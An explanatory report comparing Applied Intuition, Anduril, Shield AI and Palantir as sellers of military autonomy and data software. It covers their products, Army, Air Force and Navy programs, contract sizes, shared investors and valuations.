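# Applied Intuition and the defense technology companies Anduril, Shield AI and Palantir

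## What Applied Intuition, Anduril, Shield AI and Palantir sell

Applied Intuition is a software company in Sunnyvale, California. Qasar Younis and Peter Ludwig founded it in 2017 to sell simulation software to developers of self-driving cars. It now also sells autonomy software to the US military and its allies. This software lets a vehicle or aircraft sense, decide and move with little or no human steering. Three better-known companies also work in this market. Anduril and Shield AI sell autonomy software, often inside their own aircraft, and Palantir entered the market from the related business of organizing military data.

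### The four companies

Applied Intuition is a dual-use company, meaning it sells to both civilian and military customers. According to *Robotic Software Engineer (Drone Stack)*, a job advertisement for its drone team in Florida, the company's customers include 18 of the 20 largest carmakers, along with the trucking, construction, mining and farming industries. Its current military products are development tools and software that runs on drones, ground vehicles and boats.

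Palmer Luckey, the inventor of the Oculus Rift virtual-reality headset, started Anduril in 2017 with four others, including former Palantir employees Trae Stephens and Brian Schimpf. The company began with surveillance towers for the US border, which fed their sensor data into a program called Lattice. It now makes small drones, interceptors that ram other drones, cruise missiles and the FQ-44A, an uncrewed jet built to fly alongside crewed fighters in the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program. Anduril's framework agreement with the Pentagon could lead to thousands of Barracuda-500 missiles a year for seven years, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Air-launched Barracuda-500 munitions to be produced for U.S. military*.

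Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, founded Shield AI in 2015 with his brother Ryan and Andrew Reiter. Their first product was Nova, a quadcopter that flies into a building ahead of soldiers and sends back maps and pictures. The company's main aircraft is now the V-BAT, a surveillance drone that takes off vertically. Shield AI told Fortune (2025) that V-BATs had flown more than 35 missions in Ukraine that year and identified more than 200 Russian targets. The company is also developing an uncrewed fighter, the X-BAT, and announced a first engine run in July 2026 (Shield AI, *Newsroom*). Shield AI's autonomy software, Hivemind, flies these aircraft and many that other companies make.

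Palantir is the oldest of the four. Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and others founded it in 2003 to sell data-analysis software to intelligence agencies. Its main platforms are Gotham, for intelligence work; Foundry, which joins an organization's separate databases into one; and Maven, which helps military staffs find and track targets. Palantir is the only one of the four with publicly traded shares, so it alone must publish an annual report to the US securities regulator, such as its *Form 10-K* for 2025. Most of what outsiders know about the other three companies' products and customers comes from the companies' own announcements.

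### Applied Intuition's move from testing tools to the machine

Developers of self-driving software need to know how it will respond when a child runs into the road or a sensor fails, and they cannot wait for such events on real streets. Simulation software generates these events, runs the driving software through them many times and records the failures, but does not drive the vehicle itself. The first product Applied Intuition sold the military was this kind of tool. In 2022 the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys prototypes from commercial technology firms, chose the company to supply a platform for developing and testing the Robotic Combat Vehicle's software, Courtney Albon reported for C4ISRNET.

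Applied Intuition had some autonomy software of its own for land vehicles, and it expanded into aircraft by buying EpiSci in February 2025. EpiSci, a Silicon Valley firm founded in 2012, wrote AI software for uncrewed aircraft, ship tracking and missile-tracking satellites. Its best-known software flew the X-62A VISTA, an experimental fighter, in mock dogfights against an F-16. According to Applied Intuition's *Securing Land, Air, Sea, and Space* (2025), EpiSci brought tactical AI for jets, drones and radio networks, while Applied Intuition brought simulation, validation and integration tools. Jason Brown, who runs the company's defense business, told Albon that the purchase made commercial sense because the Pentagon wanted thousands of cheap drones, and someone would have to equip them and many older machines with autonomy software.

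Three months later the company put its defense products under two names. Axion is the set of tools that people use to build, test and operate autonomous machines, and Acuity is the software that runs on the machine. Applied Intuition's *Axion and Acuity* (2025) lists six Axion products:

- a simulator
- a control screen for operators
- a cockpit application for pilots
- a tool for developing target-recognition models
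- a tool for joining hardware and software remotely
- a training ground where AI agents improve by competing against each other

The Acuity list includes products for air combat, surveillance and strike, boats, ground vehicles, perception and electronic warfare, as well as a "decision" product that recommends courses of action to commanders.

Applied Intuition's launch post for Acuity cites the X-62A as proof that the product works. The company acquired much of that record when it bought EpiSci. EpiSci's agent flew the X-62A with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall aboard in May 2024, nine months before the sale and a year before the Acuity name existed. Shield AI also lists flights on the X-62A among its achievements, so the aircraft does not distinguish the two companies.

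Applied Intuition's *Advancing the Digital Mission Space for Air Dominance* (2025) gives the fullest account of how the two product families fit together. Former fighter pilots and air battle managers on the company's staff break a mission into separate behaviors. Engineers write some of these as fixed rules and train others by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. Rules cover whatever the aircraft must do reliably, while learned modules handle tasks such as pointing sensors, refining a maneuver or coordinating several vehicles. Engineers can check rules against military doctrine, but the company acknowledges that rules work poorly in conditions the engineers didn't foresee. It says learned behavior adapts better but needs a lot of data, is hard to inspect and may fail in rare cases.

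Engineers first test new behavior in the Axion simulator. They alternate between coarse simulations of a whole mission and detailed ones of radar, cameras and radio, and measure communication delays, how often a maneuver succeeds, and the like. They then correct the software by hand or train it further, and finally fly it on real aircraft, sometimes alongside simulated ones. As an example of speed, the company says its team took under 24 hours to find and fix, on the aircraft, a fault in an air-to-air engagement during a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This probably happened while EpiSci was still independent. If so, the quick fix is evidence for Acuity's modular design but little evidence of what the Axion tools added.

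The company presented its latest product, Drone Stack, on July 20, 2026. Applied Intuition's *Drone Stack* (2026) describes a software package for surveillance and strike missions that plans routes, navigates, coordinates several aircraft, recognizes and tracks targets, and can carry out attacks within set rules. It comes with Axle, an onboard computer with the software preinstalled. One version is a rugged box for larger aircraft, and others are smaller and cheaper. Drone makers can install the computer without writing or porting any autonomy software.

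Some of the post's claims are imprecise or lack detail. The promise of autonomy on "any aircraft" applies only to aircraft with enough computing power, a condition given elsewhere in the post. According to the post, nearly a decade of data from all kinds of vehicles helps drones fly without GPS, but there is no explanation of how data from cars or trucks would do that. Commercial and government customers are also described as using Drone Stack, but none are named.

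### The layers of a military drone

A drone searching a stretch of coast for boats has an airframe, which is its body, wings and engine, and an onboard computer that runs its autonomy software. Part of this software handles basic flight, such as holding a course and avoiding the ground. The rest, called mission autonomy, carries out the military task, for example by dividing the coast among several drones and choosing which one follows a suspicious boat. A human operator assigns the task and watches progress through control software. A battlefield data system merges the drone's reports with those of radars, ships and other units, so that commanders see one picture. Engineers use simulation and testing tools on the ground.

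| Layer | Applied Intuition | Anduril | Shield AI | Palantir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | – | FQ-44A jet, small drones, Barracuda missiles | V-BAT; X-BAT in development | – |
| Onboard computer | Axle | Within its own aircraft | Within its own aircraft | – |
| Autonomy software | Acuity, Drone Stack | Lattice for Mission Autonomy | Hivemind | MAGE, a new agent |
| Operator's control software | Axion Mission Control and Pilot Control | Lattice | Commander, a link to other firms' control systems | Maven |
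| Battlefield data system | Only a decision aid | Lattice Mesh | – | Foundry, Maven |
| Simulation and testing | Axion Sim and related tools | Tools within Lattice for Mission Autonomy | Forge, Aechelon | – |

Lattice appears in several rows because Anduril uses the name for more than one product. The original Lattice combines data from many sensors into one view for an operator. Lattice Mesh is a network that moves data between military systems. Breaking Defense (2024) reported in December that outside developers could now build applications on it. Lattice for Mission Autonomy coordinates teams of uncrewed machines.

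Palantir is strongest in the data layer, where it often works with Anduril. The U.S. Army announced in *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) that its new command system would move data through Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry together. Palantir has also begun to develop software that runs on the machine itself. According to MarketBeat, Palantir executive Shyam Sankar told investors about a live-fire exercise with MAGE, an agent that plans on board and reacts to events on the battlefield. That is the company's own description of one exercise, and outsiders cannot yet measure whether Palantir rivals Acuity or Hivemind.

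One drone can combine hardware and software from several companies. Shield AI announced that its Hivemind software flew several of the Air Force's uncrewed jets together on October 26, 2026 (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). Shield AI did not build the jets; Anduril and General Atomics make the airframes for the first round of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program.

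### Selling the aircraft or selling the software

Anduril is the clearest case of a company that sells aircraft and software together. It develops a product largely with its own money, offers it at a fixed price and keeps improving the software after delivery. *Anduril's Lattice Anchored Ecosystem*, an analysis by the market-research firm Sacra, argues that this approach gives Anduril more control over performance, prices and later sales. It puts the company's gross margin at 40 to 45 percent. EX2, an Australian trade publication, notes that partners and newly acquired subsidiaries develop much of Anduril's hardware, and that common AI software links it.

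Applied Intuition sells software that can run on vehicles from many manufacturers. It follows the model of "tier 1" suppliers in the car industry, which deliver finished subsystems, such as brakes, that carmakers build into cars sold under the carmakers' own names. Matthew Niemiec, who heads the company's aerial autonomy work, makes this comparison in the Drone Stack post and says customers "simply want to focus on building a great airplane."

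Applied Intuition argues that when a firm writes software only for an aircraft it builds, a military that wants the same ability on a second aircraft has to start the integration again, and probably has to go back to the same seller. The company says that software that runs on many airframes spreads its development cost over all of them and leaves the buyer free to change aircraft. It points to Ukraine, where hundreds of companies, many of them small and private, make cheap drones that their users expect to lose. Few of these firms could afford a large autonomy team. In July 2026, Applied Intuition's British arm signed a memorandum with the drone maker Callen-Lenz. sUAS News' *Callen-Lenz and Applied Intuition UK collaborate to advance AI-enhanced autonomous capabilities* (2026) describes it as a statement of intent to develop collaborative behaviors for Callen-Lenz's aircraft. For ground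 vehicles, Applied Intuition's *Physical AI Built for Modern Defense* claims that the company made an Army Infantry Squad Vehicle fully autonomous in ten days.

The argument is strongest where airframes are numerous and interchangeable, as in Ukraine. It is weaker for jet fighters, because few companies can build them and those that do have a strong incentive to keep the software for themselves.

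Besides orders, a supplier needs manufacturers to give it access to the flight controls, the sensors and the engineers who understand them. Shield AI put Hivemind on General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger, a large jet drone, in twelve weeks, and credited the speed to open architecture and close work with the manufacturer, according to Defence Blog's *AI takes control of Avenger drone in live tests*. A less willing manufacturer could presumably have made the work much slower.

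A software supplier also has limited control over the finished machine. If a sensor is badly placed or a flight computer responds late, the supplier can report the problem but cannot fix it alone. When Honeywell Aerospace (2026) teamed up with Shield AI, Matt Milas, who leads its defense business, said that trust "has to be engineered into the architecture, not bolted on after." Honeywell sells certified avionics, so he has an interest in this view, but the point is sound. Axle seems to partly solve the problem because Applied Intuition supplies its own computer, which removes one source of trouble but makes the company a hardware supplier too.

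Applied Intuition's hardest problem may be that its rivals also license software. Shield AI offers Hivemind in two forms, which its *Hivemind* page calls "We build it" and "You build it". In the first, Shield AI's engineers prepare the software for a customer's vehicle. In the second, the customer gets a toolkit and keeps the rights to what it makes. The toolkit closely matches Applied Intuition's product range. *Hivemind Enterprise* describes EdgeOS, which runs on the vehicle; Pilot, a catalog of ready-made behaviors; Forge, for design and testing; and Commander, which connects the vehicle to a customer's existing control system.

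Shield AI's main evidence that this toolkit speeds up development is Honeywell's experience with it. *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks* (Terrill, 2026) cites a joint statement in which the two companies say Honeywell's engineers achieved autonomous flight in six weeks, against an estimated 54. The 54 weeks are a forecast, and nobody built the same system without Hivemind for comparison. The six weeks run from the start of training in late April to the first autonomous flight of a multirotor drone in mid-June. A harder test on October 8, in which a scout drone found a target and a second aircraft flew to it and delivered a payload, took about three months more. *Honeywell and Shield AI Fly Two-Aircraft Autonomous ISR Mission Near Phoenix* (Defence Leaders, 2026) reports that the scout's detection model was Honeywell's own. The six-week figure therefore supports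 only the claim that a capable engineering firm can get a small drone flying quickly with bought software.

Anduril also licenses its software, but less freely. It describes Lattice for Mission Autonomy as hardware-agnostic in ASDNews' *Special Operations Command Selects Anduril* (2025), and ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy* (2024) says the software will run on other companies' machines. Outside developers must accept a license to write software for Lattice. Under that license, Anduril keeps all rights in the development kit, and developers may not modify the kit or use it to build incompatible versions of Lattice.

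One difference is that Applied Intuition sells no aircraft, so a drone maker that buys from it is not paying a competitor. It is unclear how much manufacturers care about this. Leonardo, the Italian helicopter maker, agreed in October 2026 to use Hivemind for an uncrewed helicopter, although Shield AI sells vertical-takeoff aircraft of its own. Nexithon Technologies' newsletter article *Leonardo Bought the Autonomy, Not the Autopilot* (2026) points out that Leonardo will own the mission code it writes while Shield AI keeps the layer underneath, on terms that neither has published. Any customer of Acuity or Drone Stack faces the same difficulty, because a military that can change its aircraft but not its autonomy software still cannot easily leave its software vendor.

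The Air Force's remedy is the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a set of standard interfaces that the government owns. Shield AI says it used parts of the architecture on the MQ-20. With such interfaces, Applied Intuition would have much less work to do to fit its software to each new aircraft, but the Air Force could also more easily replace that software with Shield AI's Hivemind.

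## Military programs in which the companies compete or work together

The Army, like the Air Force, has tried to buy the software for a military robot separately from the robot. Applied Intuition, Anduril and Palantir all won work on the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle, but Shield AI did not.

### The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle

The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle was meant to scout ahead of crewed armored vehicles and guard their flanks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025), the Army first planned three sizes and later settled on a single chassis. It hoped that better software would eventually let one soldier control several vehicles.

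Applied Intuition's award for simulation and testing tools allowed the Army to spend up to $49 million over 24 months (Applied Intuition, 2022). Breaking Defense's *Can the Army’s robotics programs build AI the Silicon Valley way?* called even that maximum "pocket change" by Pentagon standards. The program office was to use the tools on software written by the Army and by other firms.

According to the same article, the Army could not simply take over software from civilian vehicles. A self-driving car must avoid hitting anything, but a tank can run over a tree, so off-road software has to judge which obstacles the vehicle can cross. A military vehicle must also stay out of the enemy's line of fire, and may have to pick its own destinations while it searches an area. Colin Carroll, then in Applied Intuition's government relations office, said he knew of no commercial customer that wanted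 a machine to do that, and that nobody was investing commercial money in it. This limits the company's dual-use argument, because although carmakers help pay for simulators and data tools, the military has to pay for software that handles tactics.

In 2024 the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit brought in more firms, choosing eight companies for three kinds of work after receiving 110 responses, according to Breaking Defense's *Robotic moves*. Forterra, Kodiak Robotics, Neya Systems and Overland AI worked on off-road navigation. Applied Intuition competed with Scale AI, a company best known for preparing training data, for the machine learning work. Anduril and Palantir competed to be the integrator, the firm that would join all the software into one system. Applied Intuition was therefore a possible supplier to Anduril or Palantir rather than a competitor. The Army did not disclose the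 value of the contracts or say when it would pick winners.

The program ended before any vehicle entered service. After a software assessment in June 2024, an official said that industry was "nowhere near where people think" on off-road autonomy. Some companies blamed the Army, which they thought was too attached to its own troubled autonomy package. Textron learned in early March 2025 that its vehicle had won, but two months later Major General Glenn Dean told his staff that development would stop and that the future of the software program was "unknown". Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* quotes his email, along with an Army source who objected to choosing one vendor and paying almost $3 million per vehicle. Two senior defense officials later confirmed the cancellation, according to Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS,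 RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts*.

By August 2025 the Army had a successor program for ground robots, based on commercial vehicles with a price limit of $650,000 each, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*. Price and dependence on one vendor seem to have done more to end the original program than any fault in Applied Intuition's tools. There is no public record of how much of the $49 million the Army spent, or of a winner in either software contest. The award is evidence that the Army wanted the tools, but not that they helped produce a working vehicle.

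### The Air Force's uncrewed jets

The Air Force has gone further in separating software from machine. In June 2026 it gave General Atomics and Anduril production contracts for the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft and bought mission autonomy under separate contracts. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, six companies are in the software pool: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. The Air Force can buy software licenses from any of them for six years, but being in the pool does not guarantee a company a sale.

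Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won production options, which pay for the first of two six-month rounds of competition. The Air Force plans to choose a primary software provider for these first aircraft by summer 2027. It will pay the full license fee only if the software proves useful in combat roles and satisfies its operators. The Air Force wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in all, so the winner's software could be widely used.

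The Air Force did not publish the value of the software contracts. It asked Congress for more than $2.5 billion for the whole program in fiscal year 2027, according to Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones*. That request covers aircraft, research and software, so it gives little idea of what a software firm might earn.

In early tests of the government's standard interfaces, Anduril's rival Shield AI supplied the software for the YFQ-44A, the prototype of Anduril's FQ-44A, and Collins supplied the software for General Atomics' jet, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. The Air Force later added Anduril's own software to the program, as Prus reported in *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software*. The Air Force can change the mission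 autonomy software without replacing the separate software that keeps the aircraft flying. In tests with the prototypes, control passed from one company's program to another's in midair.

Anduril has the safer position in this contest because it sells aircraft whichever software wins. Shield AI earns money only from its software, but if it wins, it could supply it for both types of jet. The Air Force made that possible by requiring every software vendor to comply with its interfaces, which makes it harder for the manufacturers to keep that work for themselves.

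Applied Intuition is not in the pool. Neither Applied Intuition nor the Air Force has announced whether the company or EpiSci bid, so its absence doesn't show that the Air Force rejected its software. Timing may partly explain the absence. The Air Force had picked five firms for earlier autonomy work by July 2024 (Albon, 2024, *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen*), and Applied Intuition did not buy EpiSci until February 2025.

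Applied Intuition may be able to enter the program indirectly, through Northrop Grumman. In April 2026, Applied Intuition (2026) announced that its Acuity air-combat software had flown a Model 437 test jet from inside Prism, Northrop's mission autonomy framework. Acuity commanded several maneuvers and then passed control to another company's software during the same flight. Northrop is in the pool and could presumably offer Acuity as part of Prism, but neither company has announced such a plan, and Northrop did not win one of the three production options. The next round of aircraft may offer another opportunity. Its concept phase could end by May 2027, according to *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force’s next robot-wingman* (Novelly, 2026).

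### Army data systems

Anduril and Palantir work together on two large Army programs in which neither Applied Intuition nor Shield AI has an announced role. The larger is Next Generation Command and Control, a network of hardware and software that units use to share data and commanders use to make decisions. In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril's team a $99.6 million agreement to build a prototype for one division, according to *Army Taps Anduril for Up to $1.8B NGC2 Data Layer Rollout* (McMiler, 2026). Lockheed Martin developed a parallel system for nearly a year, and in June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer.

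The contract that followed in October is worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, according to *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026). Its base period is worth $162.8 million, about 9 percent of the total, and the rest consists of options that the Army may decline. Palantir's Foundry is also part of the data layer, but the published figures do not show what share of the money, if any, goes to Palantir.

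Evidence of how well the system works is mixed. Anduril says the system cut the time needed for artillery fire by 90 percent in one exercise, compared with older systems. Army leaders called a July 2026 test in the Mojave Desert a success but admitted the hardware performed poorly in the heat. Soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. DefenseScoop's reporters also found soldiers there using new drones that were not connected to the network.

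Those unconnected drones matter to companies that sell autonomy software. If the Army buys drones that run Acuity or Hivemind for these units, the drones will probably have to exchange data through Lattice, whose maker, Anduril, sells competing autonomy software. Anduril says that no single company should control the whole system and that the Army can add other firms' products without rebuilding it. It is still unclear how easily the Army can add a direct competitor's products.

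The second program is TITAN, a ground station mounted on a truck or light vehicle. It gathers data from satellites, aircraft, drones and ground sensors, and its AI suggests targets for long-range weapons. Analysts approve or reject each suggestion before it goes to the units that can strike. In 2024 Palantir beat RTX to a $178.4 million contract for ten prototypes. In September 2026 the Army ordered eight more stations for $192 million, according to *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (Lawrence, 2026). Of that, Palantir and its partners received $127 million, and Anduril received $65 million to build the rugged vehicle-mounted equipment, including its power and cooling.

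These are delivery orders, so they are a firmer sign of demand than the $1.8 billion ceiling. They also put Anduril in the unusual role of making the hardware for a system whose software comes mainly from Palantir. At the Mojave test, dispersed TITAN stations connected through Anduril's Lattice, so each company's product depended partly on the other's.

### Applied Intuition's partners and its work for the Navy

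Applied Intuition's agreements with manufacturers are harder to value because most have no published order. In March 2025, General Dynamics Land Systems (GDLS), which makes the Abrams tank, named both Applied Intuition and Palantir as software partners. *GDLS Announces Partnerships for Advanced Software Solutions* describes different roles for the two companies, with Applied Intuition providing autonomy and vehicle software and Palantir combining data for the user. The announcement gives no price and does not name a vehicle.

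Sierra Nevada Corporation (SNC) makes air-defense and counter-drone systems and is also on Palantir's TITAN team. SNC (2025) announced in December that it would use Applied Intuition's software to let its mobile air-defense systems drive themselves off road. That would take soldiers out of the vehicle and reduce the number of soldiers needed. However, SNC said only that the companies "will explore" opportunities, and there is no announced customer. Applied Intuition has gone somewhat further with the drone maker AEVEX, whose aircraft flew with Applied Intuition's software in an Army demonstration.

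The most ambitious of these plans is Warship OS, an operating system meant to connect a ship's navigation, autonomy and mission systems. In April 2026 Applied Intuition signed a memorandum of understanding about it with HII, the largest US shipbuilder. HII (2026) says the companies will start with ROMULUS, a family of uncrewed vessels under construction in Louisiana, and then explore using it on crewed warships. Starting with ROMULUS is plausible because HII is already building the vessels, but use on crewed warships depends on Navy requirements, and no Navy order was announced with the memorandum.

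Warship OS is easy to confuse with Palantir's Ship OS, which is meant to help shipyards and suppliers build submarines faster, not to run a ship. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025) announced the funding for Ship OS, and Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production* described the funding as an initial contract with Palantir.

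Applied Intuition is better established in the Navy's data programs. In March 2026 it delivered the first Data Edge Collection Kit, or DECK, which records a ship's sensor data, detects and classifies objects, and manages the limited satellite link to shore. Engineers ashore sort the data and retrain the models, and the ship receives the improved software over the air (Applied Intuition, 2026). Developers of self-driving cars improve their software similarly, so this is one of the clearest cases of the company applying civilian experience to military work. Applied Intuition's Jason Brown still called the program "relatively nascent" in DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026).

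Seven months later the Navy awarded a production contract for vessel detection systems on five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) describes a system that uses cameras and infrared sensors to find and follow other vessels and warns the bridge crew when one is on a dangerous course. It also sends what it detects to the ship's combat information center and keeps digital records of nearby vessels, so sailors rely less on paper logs. The contract is worth a reported $25 million, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026), which adds that the ships' names and the installation date are not public. The sum is small for the Navy, but the contract moved Applied Intuition's system from prototype to production, which never happened with the Army's vehicle.

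### The size of the contracts

Among contracts in Applied Intuition's name alone, the one with the highest published ceiling is for development tools. In January 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a production contract worth up to $171.1 million over three years for a shared platform to develop and test autonomous systems (Applied Intuition, 2025). In May 2026 the same office chose the company's tools for Autonomy Factory, which gives all the military services a common place to develop, test and certify such systems. Applied Intuition (2026) did not disclose the value of that award. Because both awards are for a shared autonomy platform for the same office, the second may include money already counted in the first.

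The further $249 million that some accounts credit to Applied Intuition is the ceiling on a purchase agreement with many vendors, which Applied Intuition (2024) itself describes as "multi-award". The Pentagon's former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) announced that 79 vendors had received agreements to supply tools for testing AI, with a limit of $15 million for each agreement award. Such an agreement settles terms in advance and does not oblige the government to buy anything. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists the same $249 million ceiling for Scale AI's agreement, with 0 percent used.

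| Contract | Company | Published amount | What the amount is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic Combat Vehicle tools, 2022 | Applied Intuition | $49 million | Ceiling over two years |
| Pentagon autonomy platform, 2025 | Applied Intuition | $171.1 million | Ceiling over three years |
| Five destroyers, 2026 | Applied Intuition | $25 million | Reported value; unclear if a ceiling |
| AI testing agreements, 2022 | 79 vendors | $249 million | Shared ceiling, no guaranteed purchase |
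| Army command and control, 2026 | Anduril | $1.8 billion | Ceiling over five years, with a $162.8 million base period |
| TITAN production, 2026 | Palantir and Anduril | $127 million and $65 million | Delivery orders |
| Ship OS, 2025 | Palantir | $448 million | Initial contract |

The Pentagon could spend at most $171.1 million under Applied Intuition's contract, while Anduril's $162.8 million covers only the base period of a larger contract. The ceiling on Anduril's contract is more than ten times as high, or about six times as high per year. McMiler mentions a separate Army contract under which Anduril could receive as much as $20 billion. Anduril's totals include a good deal of hardware, so they overstate the gap in software alone. Even so, Applied Intuition's published military contracts are much smaller than those of Anduril and Palantir.

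### Direct rivals, complements and separate markets

Of the four companies, Anduril and Shield AI compete most directly. They and Collins are competing to become the primary software provider for the Air Force's uncrewed jets. Anduril and Palantir competed to integrate the Army's ground robot, but they are partners on TITAN and the Army's command network.

Applied Intuition's products most closely resemble Shield AI's, but the two companies do not compete in any of these programs. They compete mostly for work with manufacturers. General Atomics, Honeywell and Leonardo have worked with Shield AI's Hivemind, while Northrop Grumman, SNC and HII have turned to Applied Intuition. These manufacturers are not necessarily committed to one company, and a manufacturer that uses the government's interfaces could try both.

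Applied Intuition mainly complements Palantir, as the General Dynamics partnership suggests. Its relationship with Anduril is less settled. Acuity competes with Anduril's autonomy software, but Applied Intuition's testing tools could be useful to Anduril and Shield AI if their products pass through Autonomy Factory. That could create a conflict of interest, because the Pentagon would be testing software from Applied Intuition's competitors on a platform that Applied Intuition supplies. The problem hardly arose when the company won its first Army award, because it then sold the military mainly tools. The Pentagon could limit the conflict by keeping control of the test scenarios, the results and the decision to certify.

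In other areas, the companies hardly compete or work together. Applied Intuition has no announced role in TITAN or the Army's command network, and Palantir's shipyard software does a different job from the perception system on the Navy's destroyers.

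## Shared investors and the argument for working with the military

Applied Intuition, Anduril and Shield AI sell rival autonomy software, but the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in all three. Venture firms buy shares in young companies and hope to sell the shares for much more, usually when the company goes public or a larger one buys it. Andreessen Horowitz also argues publicly that technology companies should work on national defense, and critics of defense investing argue that this advocacy is connected to the profits the firm stands to make.

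### Who has invested in whom

An empty cell in this table means a stake is unconfirmed, so the investor may have one. Palantir has no column because its shares are publicly traded, and early investors may have sold theirs long ago.

| Investor | Applied Intuition | Anduril | Shield AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Earlier backer | Co-led the May 2026 round | Already an investor in March 2025 |
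| Lux Capital | Co-led the early 2024 round, invested again in 2025 | Reportedly planned to join the 2026 round | |
| General Catalyst | Existing investor, invested again in 2025 | | |
| Elad Gil | Co-led the early 2024 round, invested again in 2025 | | |
| Founders Fund | | Reportedly planned to join the 2026 round | |

Axios reported that Lux, the individual investor Elad Gil and Porsche's venture arm led Applied Intuition's early 2024 round. Applied Intuition (2025) listed Lux, Gil and General Catalyst among the existing shareholders that invested again in June 2025. Andreessen Horowitz was not on that list, but *估值翻番至300亿美元，自动驾驶软件商Applied Intuition跻身AI独角兽顶级梯队*, an article by 董 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, names it as an earlier backer.

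DFJ Growth's *Anduril Raises $5B Series H Funding Round* confirms that Andreessen Horowitz and Thrive Capital led Anduril's latest round. Lux and Founders Fund may also have joined, but ExecutiveBiz reported only that they planned to. Latham & Watkins (2025), a law firm that advised Shield AI on a funding round, listed Andreessen Horowitz as an existing investor in Shield AI.

Founders Fund links Anduril to Palantir more closely than the table shows. Peter Thiel co-founded both the fund and Palantir, and Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens is a partner at the fund.

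Shared ownership gives an investor a reason to want the whole market to grow. Andreessen Horowitz gains if the Pentagon buys more autonomy software from any of the three companies, and it matters fairly little to the firm which one wins. But a shared investor does not show that the companies agree on prices, bids or products. Anduril and Shield AI are competing to become the Air Force's primary software provider, although Andreessen Horowitz has backed both. US antitrust law also generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies. Proof that an investor had passed one company's plans to another would be much stronger evidence of coordination than shared ownership.

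### Funding and valuations

Applied Intuition's June 2025 round raised $600 million and valued the company at $15 billion. The venture firm Kleiner Perkins and funds managed by BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, led the round. The new investors included two state funds, the Qatar Investment Authority and the Abu Dhabi Investment Council. Applied Intuition did not publish the size of either fund's stake. Both governments are US security partners, and a small stake would not necessarily give a fund any control over the company or access to its military work.

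A source told Axios that $200 million of the $600 million was new capital and $400 million was "secondary", meaning that investors bought shares from existing holders. Applied Intuition had also raised $250 million in March 2024, at a valuation of $6 billion, and $300 million that July, according to Transport Topics' *AI Vehicle Software Supplier Applied Intuition Raises $600M*.

In October 2026, The Information's *Applied Intuition Fields Offers at $30 Billion Valuation* reported that investors were willing to pay twice the 2025 price. According to 董, the company had several offers at $30 billion or more and would probably raise at least $1 billion within months. No completed deal had been reported by early December, so $15 billion is still the last valuation at which investors are known to have bought shares. The company may be in no hurry, since Andreessen Horowitz said in July that most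 of the money from earlier rounds was unspent.

Anduril's valuation has risen even faster. It was about $31 billion in June 2025, when the company raised $2.5 billion (Mathews, 2025, *With massive funding round and $31 billion valuation*). The May 2026 round raised $5 billion at a $61 billion valuation. In October, Anduril let current and former employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $90 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*). Jeans and Wang (2026), in *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*, had reported talks about a further round in July, but there has been no report that it closed.

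Fortune (2026) reported that Shield AI raised $1.5 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $12.7 billion, up from $5.6 billion. The private equity firm Advent International and the bank JPMorganChase led the round. Bloomberg Government's *Defense Startup Shield AI Nabs $2 Billion at $12.7 Billion Value* (2026) adds that Blackstone's funds put in another $500 million through preferred shares, which are normally repaid before ordinary shares if a company fails. According to Sacra, Shield AI's chief executive, Gary Steele, said in November that the company planned to raise more than $1 billion, probably in early 2027, to support production of its X-BAT fighter.

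Palantir's shares cost $163.59 on December 1, 2026, according to *If Palantir Maintains Its Growth, Here's What Its Stock Could Be Worth* (Jadeja, 2026). With roughly 2.4 billion shares, the company was worth about $390 billion.

| Company | Valuation | Annual revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Intuition | $15 billion, June 2025 | $400 million in recurring revenue, end of 2024 | About 38 |
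| Anduril | $90 billion, October 2026 | $2.2 billion, 2025 | About 41 |
| Shield AI | $12.7 billion, March 2026 | About $300 million, 2025 | About 42 |
| Palantir | About $390 billion, December 2026 | $9.3 billion, latest quarter times four | About 42 |

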